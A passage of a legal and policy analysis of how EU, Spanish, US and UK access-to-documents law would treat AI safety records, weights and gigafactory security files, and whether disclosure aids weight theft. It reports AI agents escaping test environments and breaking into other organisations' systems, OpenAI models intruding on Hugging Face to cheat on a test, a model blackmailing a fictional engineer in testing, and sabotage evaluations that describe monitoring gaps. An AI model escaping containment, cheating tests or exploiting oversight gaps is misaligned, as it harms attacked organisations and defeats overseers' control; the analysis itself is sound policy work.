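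Sison wanted the documents partly to defend himself, but officials can't consider an applicant's special need, because the regulation gives rights to the public at large. Even if they could, the security exemptions don't let them weigh that need against the harm from disclosure. The court accepted the Council's short and rather formulaic explanation because a fuller one might have revealed what the Council was protecting.

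EuroHPC could therefore withhold the pathogen chapter with a brief explanation, and a court would be unlikely to overrule it. The same is true of the part of the intrusion report that traces how the thief moved between systems. The evaluation's overall findings are harder to withhold under the exemption. EuroHPC would have to explain how someone could do harm knowing only that a model gave usable instructions in 12 of 200 attempts. It might reply that a terrorist could use the figure to choose a model, but if the model is on sale, a terrorist could get the same information by testing it.

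Requesters can sometimes win even under light review. Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, asked for a legal opinion on talks with the United States about bank transfer data. The Council cited the exemption for international relations, which is also absolute. In *Council v in 't Veld* (2014), the Court of Justice upheld the partial annulment of the Council's decision, because the Council hadn't shown how releasing the passages on the legal basis for the talks would harm the negotiations. An institution risks the same result if it withholds a whole document for a reason that justifies withholding only one chapter.

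An institution also needs the originating body's consent to release a document classified as confidential or higher. This rule covers documents from EU bodies, governments and international organisations, so a developer can't obtain a veto by marking its evaluation "secret". But a foreign government that tested the model and sent its results to the AI Office could block their release if the Commission held them as classified.

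### Sea-Watch v Frontex

Sea-Watch, a German charity that rescues people in the Mediterranean, asked the EU's border agency, Frontex, for documents about its aerial surveillance there on 30 July 2021. The charity wanted to check that nobody had unlawfully sent migrants back to danger. Frontex found 73 documents and refused to release any, even in part.

Sea-Watch largely lost its case against Frontex in *Judgment of the General Court (Sixth Chamber)* (General Court of the European Union, 2024), but the ruling supports the security exemption less than the result suggests. Frontex had given a second reason, usually personal privacy, for withholding 71 of the 73 documents, and Sea-Watch hadn't challenged those reasons. Frontex withheld only the other two, both daily reports, on public security grounds alone. Even for these, Sea-Watch had argued that Frontex's explanation was inadequate, not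 that it was wrong, so the judges never decided whether release would have helped criminals.

Frontex explained that the two reports showed where it operated and with what equipment. Smugglers could use this to change their routes, and because the operation was continuing, details of a past day would help them predict later ones. The court found this explanation precise enough. A supercomputing centre could make a similar argument about last year's intrusion if it still used the same login system, but it would have more trouble once it had replaced that system.

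Frontex lost on the photographs. The court had ordered it to produce the documents for the judges alone, and the judges found more than 100 photographs in 29 documents where Frontex hadn't mentioned any. An agency can't justify withholding photographs it hasn't acknowledged, so the court annulled the refusal for all the photographs and videos. Frontex then had to decide again and could still refuse. Sea-Watch complained that the ruling entrenched the agency's impunity at Europe's borders.

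The court also considered partial access, which Frontex had refused partly because what was left after redaction would be of no use. The judges said that an institution can't decide what is useful to a requester, but they examined the documents and found mostly maps, coordinates and technical tables, which would make little sense after redaction. They accepted that redacting them would take a disproportionate amount of work.

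A raw intrusion report is full of network diagrams and machine addresses, and redacting them would probably leave little to read. An evaluation is mostly prose, so EuroHPC could remove one chapter and leave the rest readable. Partial access therefore separates the two kinds of document fairly well, though this has more to do with their format than with the danger of releasing them. If a facility wrote a plain-language summary of each incident, it could no longer argue that redaction would leave nothing useful, and the public could request a document it could understand.

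### Details that combine

Frontex also argued that outsiders could combine the equipment details with other sources to work out where its aircraft and ships usually went. The General Court counted this as part of an adequate explanation.

The General Court examined the argument more closely in an earlier case, *Izuzquiza and Semsrott v Frontex* (2019). Two transparency campaigners had asked for the name, flag and type of each ship that Frontex had used in the central Mediterranean one summer. The court agreed that smugglers could look up the names in public ship-tracking data and find the vessels. The campaigners objected that Frontex had already publicised some of these details, but they lost the case.

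EU judges are receptive to the mosaic argument, at least when an agency can identify the other source and say what a reader would learn by combining the two. A facility's operator can often do this. For example, the version number of its login software is harmless by itself, but someone could look it up in a public database of known flaws. Combining an evaluation with the obvious other sources would mostly reveal commercial secrets, such as how much data a company used, and EuroHPC can't use the mosaic argument to turn a commercial secret into a public security matter.

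### Investigation files and the general presumption

An AI regulator can also use the exemption for inspections, investigations and audits, which is weighed against the public interest in disclosure but doesn't depend on danger. A requester who argues that the public interest is stronger will usually lose, as the environmental group ClientEarth did in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2024).

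ClientEarth asked the Commission for documents on how France and Denmark enforced EU fishing rules. Eleven of the twelve documents still in dispute when the case reached court were final audit reports. EU legislators were revising the rules at the time, and ClientEarth said it couldn't take part properly in that process without the reports. The General Court found this convincing but still ruled against ClientEarth. The Court of Justice agreed, because anyone interested in environmental legislation could make the same argument about any relevant document, and the exemption would then protect nothing. A requester has to point to specific circumstances that make the need for the particular documents pressing.

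"People should know how dangerous AI models are" would fail this test. The Lisbon resident would do better with something like "this agent broke into my hospital's network, and the hospital doesn't know what it copied".

The Court of Justice also noted that the rule giving priority to information on emissions doesn't apply to investigations. Legislators who copied that rule for AI safety results would need to decide whether to copy this exception too. If they did, the AI Office could keep a company's test results from the public by opening an investigation into them.

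In *ClientEarth*, as in many earlier cases, the Commission also relied on a general presumption of confidentiality, which spares it from considering partial access. The General Court rejected ClientEarth's claim that such a presumption was incompatible with environmental law, and the appeal didn't reopen the point. EU courts have accepted other presumptions for cartel and state aid files, and for infringement proceedings against member states. One of their reasons in competition cases is that special rules already limit what the companies under investigation may see, and an outsider requesting access shouldn't see more than they do.

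Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that the Commission formally listed its presumptions in 2024. The Commission extended them to proceedings under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's two main laws on large online platforms, without citing any case law.

A requester soon tested the DSA presumption by asking for the risk assessment that the social network X had to prepare for 2023. The Commission refused without assessing the report individually, citing X's commercial interests and its own open investigation. The European Ombudsman (2026) found it unreasonable to apply a presumption to this report. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, her decision of 7 May called for the widest possible access, including to passages X had blacked out in its published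 version.

This is the closest precedent for an AI developer's model report. X had to write its risk assessment regardless of any investigation, just as a signatory of the Code of Practice routinely has to send the AI Office a model report. It would be odd if such a document became entirely secret because officials later grew suspicious of its author. But the Ombudsman's view doesn't bind the Commission, which defended the presumption through more than a year of her inquiry, and a court might side with the Commission.

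### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office now has a file on real incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that by early September the Commission had begun using its new powers under the AI Act, asking some leading developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models that escape control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating two companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both had already handed over documents voluntarily,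 but the AI Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

No formal proceedings had begun by 6 December. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter expected proceedings to open in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

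If the Lisbon resident asked for the replies now, the Commission would probably cite the investigation exemption, even if it had not opened formal proceedings. In *France v Schlyter* (2017), the Court of Justice defined an investigation as a structured and formal procedure for collecting and analysing information so that an institution can take a position. Binding requests under the AI Act seem to meet that definition.

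The Commission's case for a general presumption would be stronger once it opened proceedings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets only the company under investigation see the file, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. Even then, the company's outside lawyers and experts see more than its own staff. These restrictions resemble the ones that persuaded judges to accept a presumption for cartel files. The regulation's rule against disclosing business secrets, which adds detail to Article 78 of the AI Act, covers documents obtained for proceedings the Commission has opened, but doesn't clearly cover the replies the Commission received in the autumn.

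The implementing regulation could also help requesters. The Commission may require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every passage it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. After an investigation, the file could therefore already contain public versions of the most important papers.

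An investigation eventually ends, and its exemption can't last indefinitely. The other exemptions then decide, perhaps along these lines.

| Paper in the AI Office's file | Subject | Likely treatment after the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's questions | Both | Release most of them |
| Developer's narrative of what the agent did | Behaviour | Release, without attack methods that others could reuse |
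| Agent's complete logs | Behaviour and defences | Withhold most of them |
| Design of the test environment | Defences | Withhold while it or similar ones remain in use |
| Names of the organisations attacked | Victims | Release if they have spoken publicly; otherwise consult them |
| Model report sent before the incident | Behaviour | Assess page by page |

The logs show that behaviour and defences can be hard to separate, because an account of an agent's escape describes both the model and the flaw it exploited, often in the same sentence. Officials could separate the two by describing what the agent was trying to do and how it treated its instructions, while leaving out the commands it used. The public could learn a great deal from a sentence such as "The agent found a flaw in the network settings and kept going after it recognised that the target was real", which would be of very little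 use to an intruder.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, even beyond the access that the developer's own staff have. As with an auditor's visit to a gigafactory, the Commission would hold the weights only if officials took a copy away. The commercial and security exemptions would almost certainly still protect that copy, but it is safer not to make one.

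### Incident reports under NIS2

The operator of a gigafactory will also send incident reports to cybersecurity authorities, because NIS2 covers data centres and cloud services. It must send a first warning within 24 hours, an initial assessment within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after the assessment, covering the incident's severity, likely cause and remedies. A 2024 implementing regulation treats a malicious breach of data confidentiality in a data centre as a significant incident. The theft of a customer's weights would therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover such a theft.

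NIS2 requires authorities to protect confidential information when they exchange it, but it doesn't exempt incident reports about a facility's defences from access laws. A requester would normally write to the national authority that received the report, which would decide under national law. For Móra la Nova, Spanish law would require officials to weigh any security risk against the public interest in disclosure, as the Supreme Court insisted in the BOSCO case.

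Whether a refusal to disclose is justified should depend a good deal on timing. The 24-hour warning may describe an attack still under way. By the time of the final report, the operator may have fixed the vulnerability, and a refusal that was clearly justified in the first week is harder to defend a year later. The authority can also tell the public about an incident on its own initiative, or make the operator do so, if this would help deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest. It must consult the operator first.

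National contact points send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, anonymised totals every three months. The Lisbon resident could request these totals under Regulation 1049/2001, and ENISA would have little reason to refuse unless there were so few gigafactories that a total of one would identify the site. EuroHPC and other EU bodies report incidents in their own systems to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security service, on much the same timetable. Regulation 1049/2001 applies to those reports, and its public security exemption is absolute. Reports on the same break-in could therefore be subject to one test in Spain and another in Brussels.

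### The United States after Milner

The US Freedom of Information Act has no general security exemption, but for 30 years courts let agencies stretch an exemption for "internal personnel rules and practices" to cover almost any internal document that could help someone break the law.

*Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) narrowed the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for "internal personnel rules and practices". Glen Milner, a Washington state resident, asked for maps and data showing how far an explosion at a naval munitions depot in Puget Sound would reach. The Navy refused, saying they would help an attacker. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that "personnel" refers to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, which do not include explosives maps. The justices accepted that the Navy might have good reason to keep the maps secret, but said it could rely on other exemptions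 or ask Congress for a new one.

Classification is the most secure alternative. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information on weapons of mass destruction, and on the vulnerabilities of facilities and systems that matter to national security, if disclosure could be expected to damage national security. These categories would cover a pathogen chapter and a weapons laboratory's security plan. The government must own, produce or control the information, so a department can't classify a company's private evaluation just because the contents are worrying. Officials also can't classify a document to avoid embarrassment.

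The order also adopts a version of the combination argument by letting officials classify a set of unclassified facts that together reveal something sensitive. American judges tend to defer to officials on this. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of universities that had taken part in its mind-control research, because a reader could use them to work out who the researchers were.

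Agencies can also invoke the exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or physical safety. In *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. International Boundary and Water Commission* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington applied this exemption to maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Mexican border failed, reasoning that law enforcement includes preventing attacks. A year later, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, the same court let the government withhold a plan for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency. The agency didn't have to identify the people whom release would endanger.

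A Department of Energy laboratory could use these rulings to protect the guards' plans for a supercomputer site. The rulings would be less useful for protecting government scientists' tests of whether a model could help make a pathogen, because a scientific test isn't obviously a law-enforcement record. If the scientists wrote up the results themselves, without confidential material from the developer, the commercial exemption wouldn't easily cover the report either. The department would then have to classify the dangerous pages or find a statute that protects them. Congress has mostly filled the gap that *Milner* left for information about facilities, but not for information about model behaviour.

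Several statutes protect records about facilities. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 exempts from disclosure the security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and exempts those reports from federal and state access laws. After *Milner*, Congress also let the Secretary of Defense withhold information about the vulnerabilities of military infrastructure, including explosives data, if the public interest in disclosure doesn't outweigh the reasons for secrecy. That public interest test wouldn't apply to a company's evaluation.

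No federal statute appears to exempt model weights by name from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set security requirements for the AI it buys, but that provision doesn't exempt records from FOIA. A statute passed since 2009 can create an exemption only if it cites the FOIA provision that recognises exemptions in other statutes, so Congress is unlikely to exempt weights by accident. An agency that wanted to withhold weights would have to argue that they weren't its records, or that they were classified or trade secrets.

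Some state laws distinguish more closely between models and facilities. New York lets agencies withhold records that would jeopardise the security of their information technology. California protects records that would expose a public agency's computer systems to attack. Neither provision obviously applies to a finding that a chatbot lies to its testers. California needed a separate exclusion in SB 53 to keep developers' reports on their models from the public.

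### National security certificates in the United Kingdom

When British officials refuse a request on national security grounds, a Cabinet minister or the Attorney General can sign a certificate that the exemption is needed. The certificate is conclusive on that point unless a tribunal finds that the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. It doesn't settle the public interest test, so a requester who accepts the certificate can still argue that the public interest favours release.

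A different, absolute exemption covers information that came from, or relates to, listed security bodies such as GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, isn't listed and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has to answer information requests. If the National Cyber Security Centre helped the institute write a chapter on hacking for an evaluation report, that chapter could be absolutely exempt while the one on persuasion was not. In *Corderoy v Information Commissioner* (2017), a case about legal advice on a drone strike in Syria, the Upper Tribunal expected officials to separate material covered by this exemption from the rest where they reasonably could.

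This exemption depends more on who contributed to a document than on how it could be used, so it fully protects even an innocuous paragraph from GCHQ but not an alarming one from a university. The University of Bristol would more naturally withhold an intrusion report on Isambard-AI under the exemption for preventing crime, which requires it to show likely harm and weigh the public interest. Authorities regularly use that exemption for details of their computer security, and the Information Commissioner accepts that such details can help an attacker when pieced together.

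Neither the Commissioner nor a tribunal seems to have published a decision on the AI Security Institute's unpublished evaluations. The institute would have a good argument for withholding instructions for misuse. It could also argue that developers give it early access voluntarily and might stop if it published more than they expected. However, the exemption for information received in confidence covers what the developer supplied, not what the institute's own staff found by testing the model. The institute would probably have to show, for each of those findings, why the public interest favoured keeping it secret.

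## Whether released safety records would help someone steal weights

To keep a finding secret, the AI Security Institute would have to explain what harm releasing it would do. Officials and companies often answer that release would be a "security risk", which can mean three different harms. Someone could steal the model's weights. A competitor could build a similar model without the weights. Or someone could use a dangerous finding, such as the pathogen chapter in the Lisbon case, to hurt people.

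To steal weights, a thief has to get into the system that stores them, obtain an unencrypted copy and send terabytes out of the building before anybody notices. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which studies how a thief could shrink the file, assumes that the thief has already broken into the server. A document helps with theft only if it makes one of these steps easier. A model's score on a chemistry test does not, but a document could if it named the administrators, identified login software with a known flaw, or gave the size of transfer that sets off an alarm.

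The table gives rough judgements of how much the release of each kind of record would add to each harm.

| Record | Theft of weights | Imitation by a competitor | Misuse of a dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Total, since the reader now has them | Total | High if the model is dangerous |
| Facility defences | High until the operator changes them | Low | Low |
| Training methods | Low | High | Low, except for methods that create dangerous abilities |
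| Capability evaluations | Low | Low to moderate | High for a few passages |
| Behavioural incidents | Low, unless the record describes an open flaw | Low | Moderate if others could reuse the attack |
| Data summaries | Very low | Low to moderate | Very low |

### Arguments that switch harms

Suppose EuroHPC consults the company about the Lisbon resident's request, and the company objects that release would endanger its weights. When EuroHPC asks how, the company says the scores would show rivals where it had concentrated its training. That could well be true, but it is a risk of imitation rather than theft. The difference matters in law because a company that passes off a commercial worry as a public security one avoids the public interest test.

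Loose use of the word "theft" makes it easy to confuse imitating a model with stealing its weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, applies the word to companies that allegedly used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, spoke of "theft via distillation" in a remark quoted by Just Security. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move one model's reasoning into another, which could make imitation cheaper. None of this requires a copy of the weights, and keeping evaluations secret would not have prevented it.

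Companies also tend to give several reasons for secrecy at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accept that developers have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, such as intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model, but add that silence can also hide the use of copyrighted work. A list of scraped websites might help a publisher sue the developer, but it is hard to see how it would help someone steal the model's weights.

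Supporters of disclosure also switch arguments. A campaigner may argue that the public needs to know whether a model is dangerous, then ask for the training code, from which the public would learn very little about the danger.

### How weights and secrets have got out

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks don't contradict this, because both apparently began with someone who had a legitimate copy. Most other known cases involve secrets other than weights, or people using a model without having a copy of it.

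Several cases involve insiders. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to his personal cloud account. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. A judge threw out part of the conviction in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The harm was imitation, and of the items in the table, the documents most resembled the training methods.

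In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The charge remains unproven. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

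The closest case to a gigafactory is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. For a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" here means the passwords and keys that let people and programs into a system. Later that month, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

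A Taiwanese report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes the incomplete models as model weights. If the intruders kept copies, Fireworks would be an exception to what Bengio and colleagues found, though an incomplete model may be of little use. Weights may not have been the target. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes the first attack to a criminal group that wanted money. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' paid access to models and resell it. These attacks have cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day.

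Outsiders also gained access through partners to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. In April 2026, members of a private online chat group reportedly began using it on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the training company Mercor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This let them use the model, which is different from having its weights.

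This is the best real example of the combination argument, because a detail about Anthropic's habits became useful once someone had a login. But the detail came from a break-in, not an official release. The case is a bigger problem for graded disclosure, because each outside evaluator with deep access has credentials that might let a stranger in, while publishing an evaluation gives nobody new credentials.

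Leaks also happen by accident. According to the OECD entry, Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error in March 2026.

No published account of these cases traces the loss to a released evaluation, risk report or incident record. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only eight episodes, even with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks included and the Fireworks breaches counted as two. Suppose that released safety records contribute to a share *p* of all such episodes. The chance of finding no trace of them in eight is

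(1 − *p*)⁸,

which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 31%. So safety records could contribute to almost a third of cases without the public record giving much sign of it.

Even that calculation gives the eight known cases too much weight, because it assumes that they are a random sample and that investigators would have recognised a safety record's role. Companies don't detect every theft, and a government that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet. The steps a thief has to take are therefore better evidence than the list of known cases.

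### What developers have already published

Developers have published long safety documents for years. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of one test. It also reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Both findings are alarming, but neither describes the servers that store the weights. The second finding shows that the model's advice was useful but does not include the advice itself.

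Anthropic also published an outline of its defences when it adopted its present security standard in 2025. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including joint approval for access to weights and limits on the rate at which data could leave. A thief could learn from this that copying the weights quickly might not work, but not what rate is permitted, which would be much more useful. Companies can therefore disclose what kinds of protection they have without disclosing the settings.

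Incident records are harder to write safely. OpenAI explained that in July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to find secret information that would let them cheat on a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder got in through software that processes datasets, collected credentials and moved into other systems over a weekend. Both attackers and people who run similar sites could learn something from that account. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives publicly asked OpenAI for more detail.

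OpenAI published a fuller report in August. The models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Readers can see from these numbers how serious the incident was without learning where OpenAI keeps its secrets now.

Published results might affect which model a thief targets. A finding that one model is much better at hacking than its rivals makes its weights more attractive to a criminal or a spy agency. This is probably the most plausible way for an ordinary evaluation to contribute to theft. But developers advertise the same abilities when they launch a model. Anthropic, for example, publicised that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After an announcement like that, a thief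 would learn little more from an evaluation's overall score. The concern about targeting is stronger for a model that a company uses only internally and has never mentioned.

### What research on software flaws suggests

Direct research on whether AI safety records would help someone steal model weights is hard to find. The closest substitute is research on software flaws, where people have argued for decades about whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more.

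Disclosing a software flaw does attract attackers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises work by Bilge and Dumitras, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, so secrecy had left the victims exposed. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times, which put everyone who hadn't yet installed a repair at greater risk.

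Most flaws attract much less interest. In another study summarised there, Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 flaws and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. This code appeared after a median of 2 days but a mean of 91, so a fixed waiting period would be too long for some flaws and too short for others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) adds that many flaws with public code never lead to an attack, and that many attackers use unpublished code.

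Publication also puts pressure on those who can fix security flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to notify victims of breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, a modest benefit, but if secrecy protected people, we would expect an increase.

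How much a released safety record would help an attacker depends heavily on how detailed it is. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports that flaw notices historically didn't give attackers enough detail to reproduce the problem, and that many attacks began only after a researcher published a working demonstration. That supports redaction of released records. But attackers can also learn from traces that nobody thinks of as a disclosure. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) tested an attacker who searched Firefox's public repair records for security fixes that users hadn't received yet. This lengthened the period in which the attacker could exploit a flaw by factors of 9.4 and 10.1 for the two versions studied.

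AI may be making vague notices more dangerous. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared how well AI systems attacked and repaired software in five test environments whose tasks weren't public. Repair scored higher in two and attack in three. The largest gap was 0.603 for attack against 0.083 for repair. Each environment had at most 14 comparisons, so this is weak evidence about the wider world, but it is a reason not to assume that a vague notice will stay safe because similar ones did in 2015.

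A flaw notice is useful to the thousands of people who need to repair the software they run, but only the operator can repair a gigafactory. Publishing a gigafactory's incident log in the first week would therefore help attackers and give almost nobody except customers anything to do. After Fireworks told Notion, a software company, about the breach, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. An operator can warn its customers privately, though, and publish an account after repairing the fault so that other facilities can look for the same weakness.

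Early accounts can also be wrong. In its first notice, Fireworks reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, as 林 recounts, but about a month later it confirmed that intruders had reached both. A facility that publishes incident summaries should expect to correct them.

### A request for seven records

Suppose that in 2029 a journalist in Madrid writes to EuroHPC and to the host of a Spanish gigafactory. EuroHPC only buys computing time there. Public bodies own 60% of the host company's shares, so Spain's transparency law covers the company. A commercial developer trained a model on the consortium's share of the time and has been selling it in the EU for six months. During the training run, someone got into the site with an administrator's stolen password, and the operator has since replaced the login system. No contract required the developer to give its evaluation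 to EuroHPC or the host. The journalist asks for seven things.

She will almost certainly not get the weights. EuroHPC doesn't have them, and the host at most stores a copy for its customer. If a Spanish judge decided that the host held the weights, the developer would have a very strong commercial interest in keeping them secret, and partial release wouldn't be possible.

The developer keeps its training settings. The host's scheduling software records the job, but the host would have good commercial grounds to withhold that record. If the host already has quarterly totals for the whole site, it should release them.

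The **data summary** is easy, since the AI Act requires the developer to publish it. Either body can tell her where to find it.

Neither body has the dangerous-capability evaluation, so there is no need to consider the exemptions. Unless she can show that one of them does have it, she will have to rely on whatever summary the developer has published.

The incident log is on the host's computers and consists mostly of machine addresses and commands, so redaction would leave very little. The requester would do better to ask for the final report that the host had to send to the national cybersecurity authority under NIS2. The host has to weigh the security risk of releasing it against the public interest. That risk is much smaller now that the old login system is gone, and other customers have a strong interest in knowing what happened. The host could release the report with technical identifiers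 removed.

EuroHPC's governing board receives the yearly audit. EuroHPC may refuse access to it while still following up the auditors' findings, because release could undermine the audit's purpose. A general appeal to transparency won't overcome that refusal. When the follow-up ends, EuroHPC should release the findings on how the site used public computing time, with prices and security details removed.

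The **site security plan** describes defences that are still in use. The host has the full plan, and EuroHPC probably has an earlier version from the tender. EuroHPC can rely on the absolute exemption for public security. The host has to weigh the public interest, but a plan showing where the guards and alarms are is probably among the strongest cases for refusal under Spanish law. The requester might get the headings and the names of the standards the site follows.

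In the table, "very high" confidence means a chance above 95%, "high" about 85% and "moderate" about 65%. These are estimates based on the rulings, because no court has decided a request like this one.

| Record | Who has it | Main obstacle | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer; host may store a copy for it | Not held for the host's own purposes; commercial interests | Full refusal | Very high |
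| Training settings | Developer; host has job records | Mostly not held; commercial interests | No settings, perhaps site-wide totals | High |
| Data summary | Developer, which publishes it | None | She reads the public version | Very high |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Developer | Not held | No document | High |
| Incident log | Host | Security, weighed against the public interest | Log refused; redacted final report released | Moderate |
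| Yearly audit | EuroHPC and host | Purpose of audits; commercial interests | Partial release after the follow-up | Moderate |
| Site security plan | Host; EuroHPC has a tender version | Public security | Refusal, apart from headings and standards | High |

Only the release of the log and the plan depends on security arguments, and these are also the records most likely to help someone steal weights. The requester can't get the evaluation because nobody sent it to a public body.

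### The same request with one fact changed

If EuroHPC owned part of the machines, it would probably receive inspection reports and fuller accounts of incidents, so the requester could ask for more. She might not see more, because EuroHPC's security exemption is absolute, and EuroHPC could withhold in Luxembourg a page that the host had to release in Spain. The result for the weights would be the same, since owning a disk doesn't mean holding a customer's files, although the developer would be slightly less comfortable. EuroHPC wouldn't have an evaluation either, unless its ownership agreement required one.

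**The state made the model.** Suppose a Spanish regional employment agency trained the model to match jobseekers with vacancies. The agency holds the settings, the evaluation and the weights, all made in the course of its public duties. After BOSCO, it would have trouble withholding the settings and evaluation on commercial grounds, because it has no market to protect. The requester would probably get most of both.

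A request for the weights would have a roughly even chance of success, though the Galician case may soon shift the odds either way. The risk of theft would hardly matter, since nobody would need to steal published weights. The agency would have stronger arguments about privacy and misuse. A model trained on jobseekers' files might repeat personal details, and an official can't redact those from a weights file. The Swiss developers of Apertus avoided much of this difficulty by choosing their data with publication in mind.

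**The AI Office already has the evaluation.** The journalist should now write to the Commission, since EuroHPC's answer doesn't change. She has a somewhat better than even chance of getting the list of risks tested and the overall conclusions. The Commission would withhold the examples of dangerous answers on security grounds and the developer's own testing tools on commercial grounds. It would probably argue that the developer's published summary already meets the public's need, an argument that succeeded in the iBorderCtrl case. She would have a good reply if the summary left out an important conclusion. If the Commission had opened proceedings against the developer, she would be unlikely to get anything before they ended.

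### Evaluations that describe defences

A single document can belong to two rows of the first table, which is a weakness of sorting records by type. For example, evaluators who test whether a model could sabotage its developer need to describe the safeguards the model would face. They may explain which actions the monitoring software records, how soon a person reviews an alert and which passwords the model can reach. A dishonest employee who wanted to steal the weights would face many of the same safeguards and could learn about them from the evaluation.

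Such an evaluation might contain three findings. The model got out of its test environment in 4 of 200 runs. It used a password that engineers had left in a shared folder. Staff review alerts from that environment only on weekdays. An official could release the first finding at once and the second after the engineers had changed the password and cleared the folder. The third should stay secret as long as it is true. The public would still learn how often the model escaped, which is what most people would want to know.

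Redaction works less well when the weakness is the finding. A finding that a company's monitoring is poor encourages a thief even with every detail removed. It doesn't show the thief how to get in, and METR and Anthropic have both published roughly this kind of finding about Anthropic. But a hint can be enough for a skilled attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes how Microsoft fixed a flaw in its file-sharing program, SharePoint, in 2025, and Chinese state hackers began exploiting a similar, unfixed flaw days later. An operator should therefore look for related weaknesses before it publishes an account of the one it has fixed.

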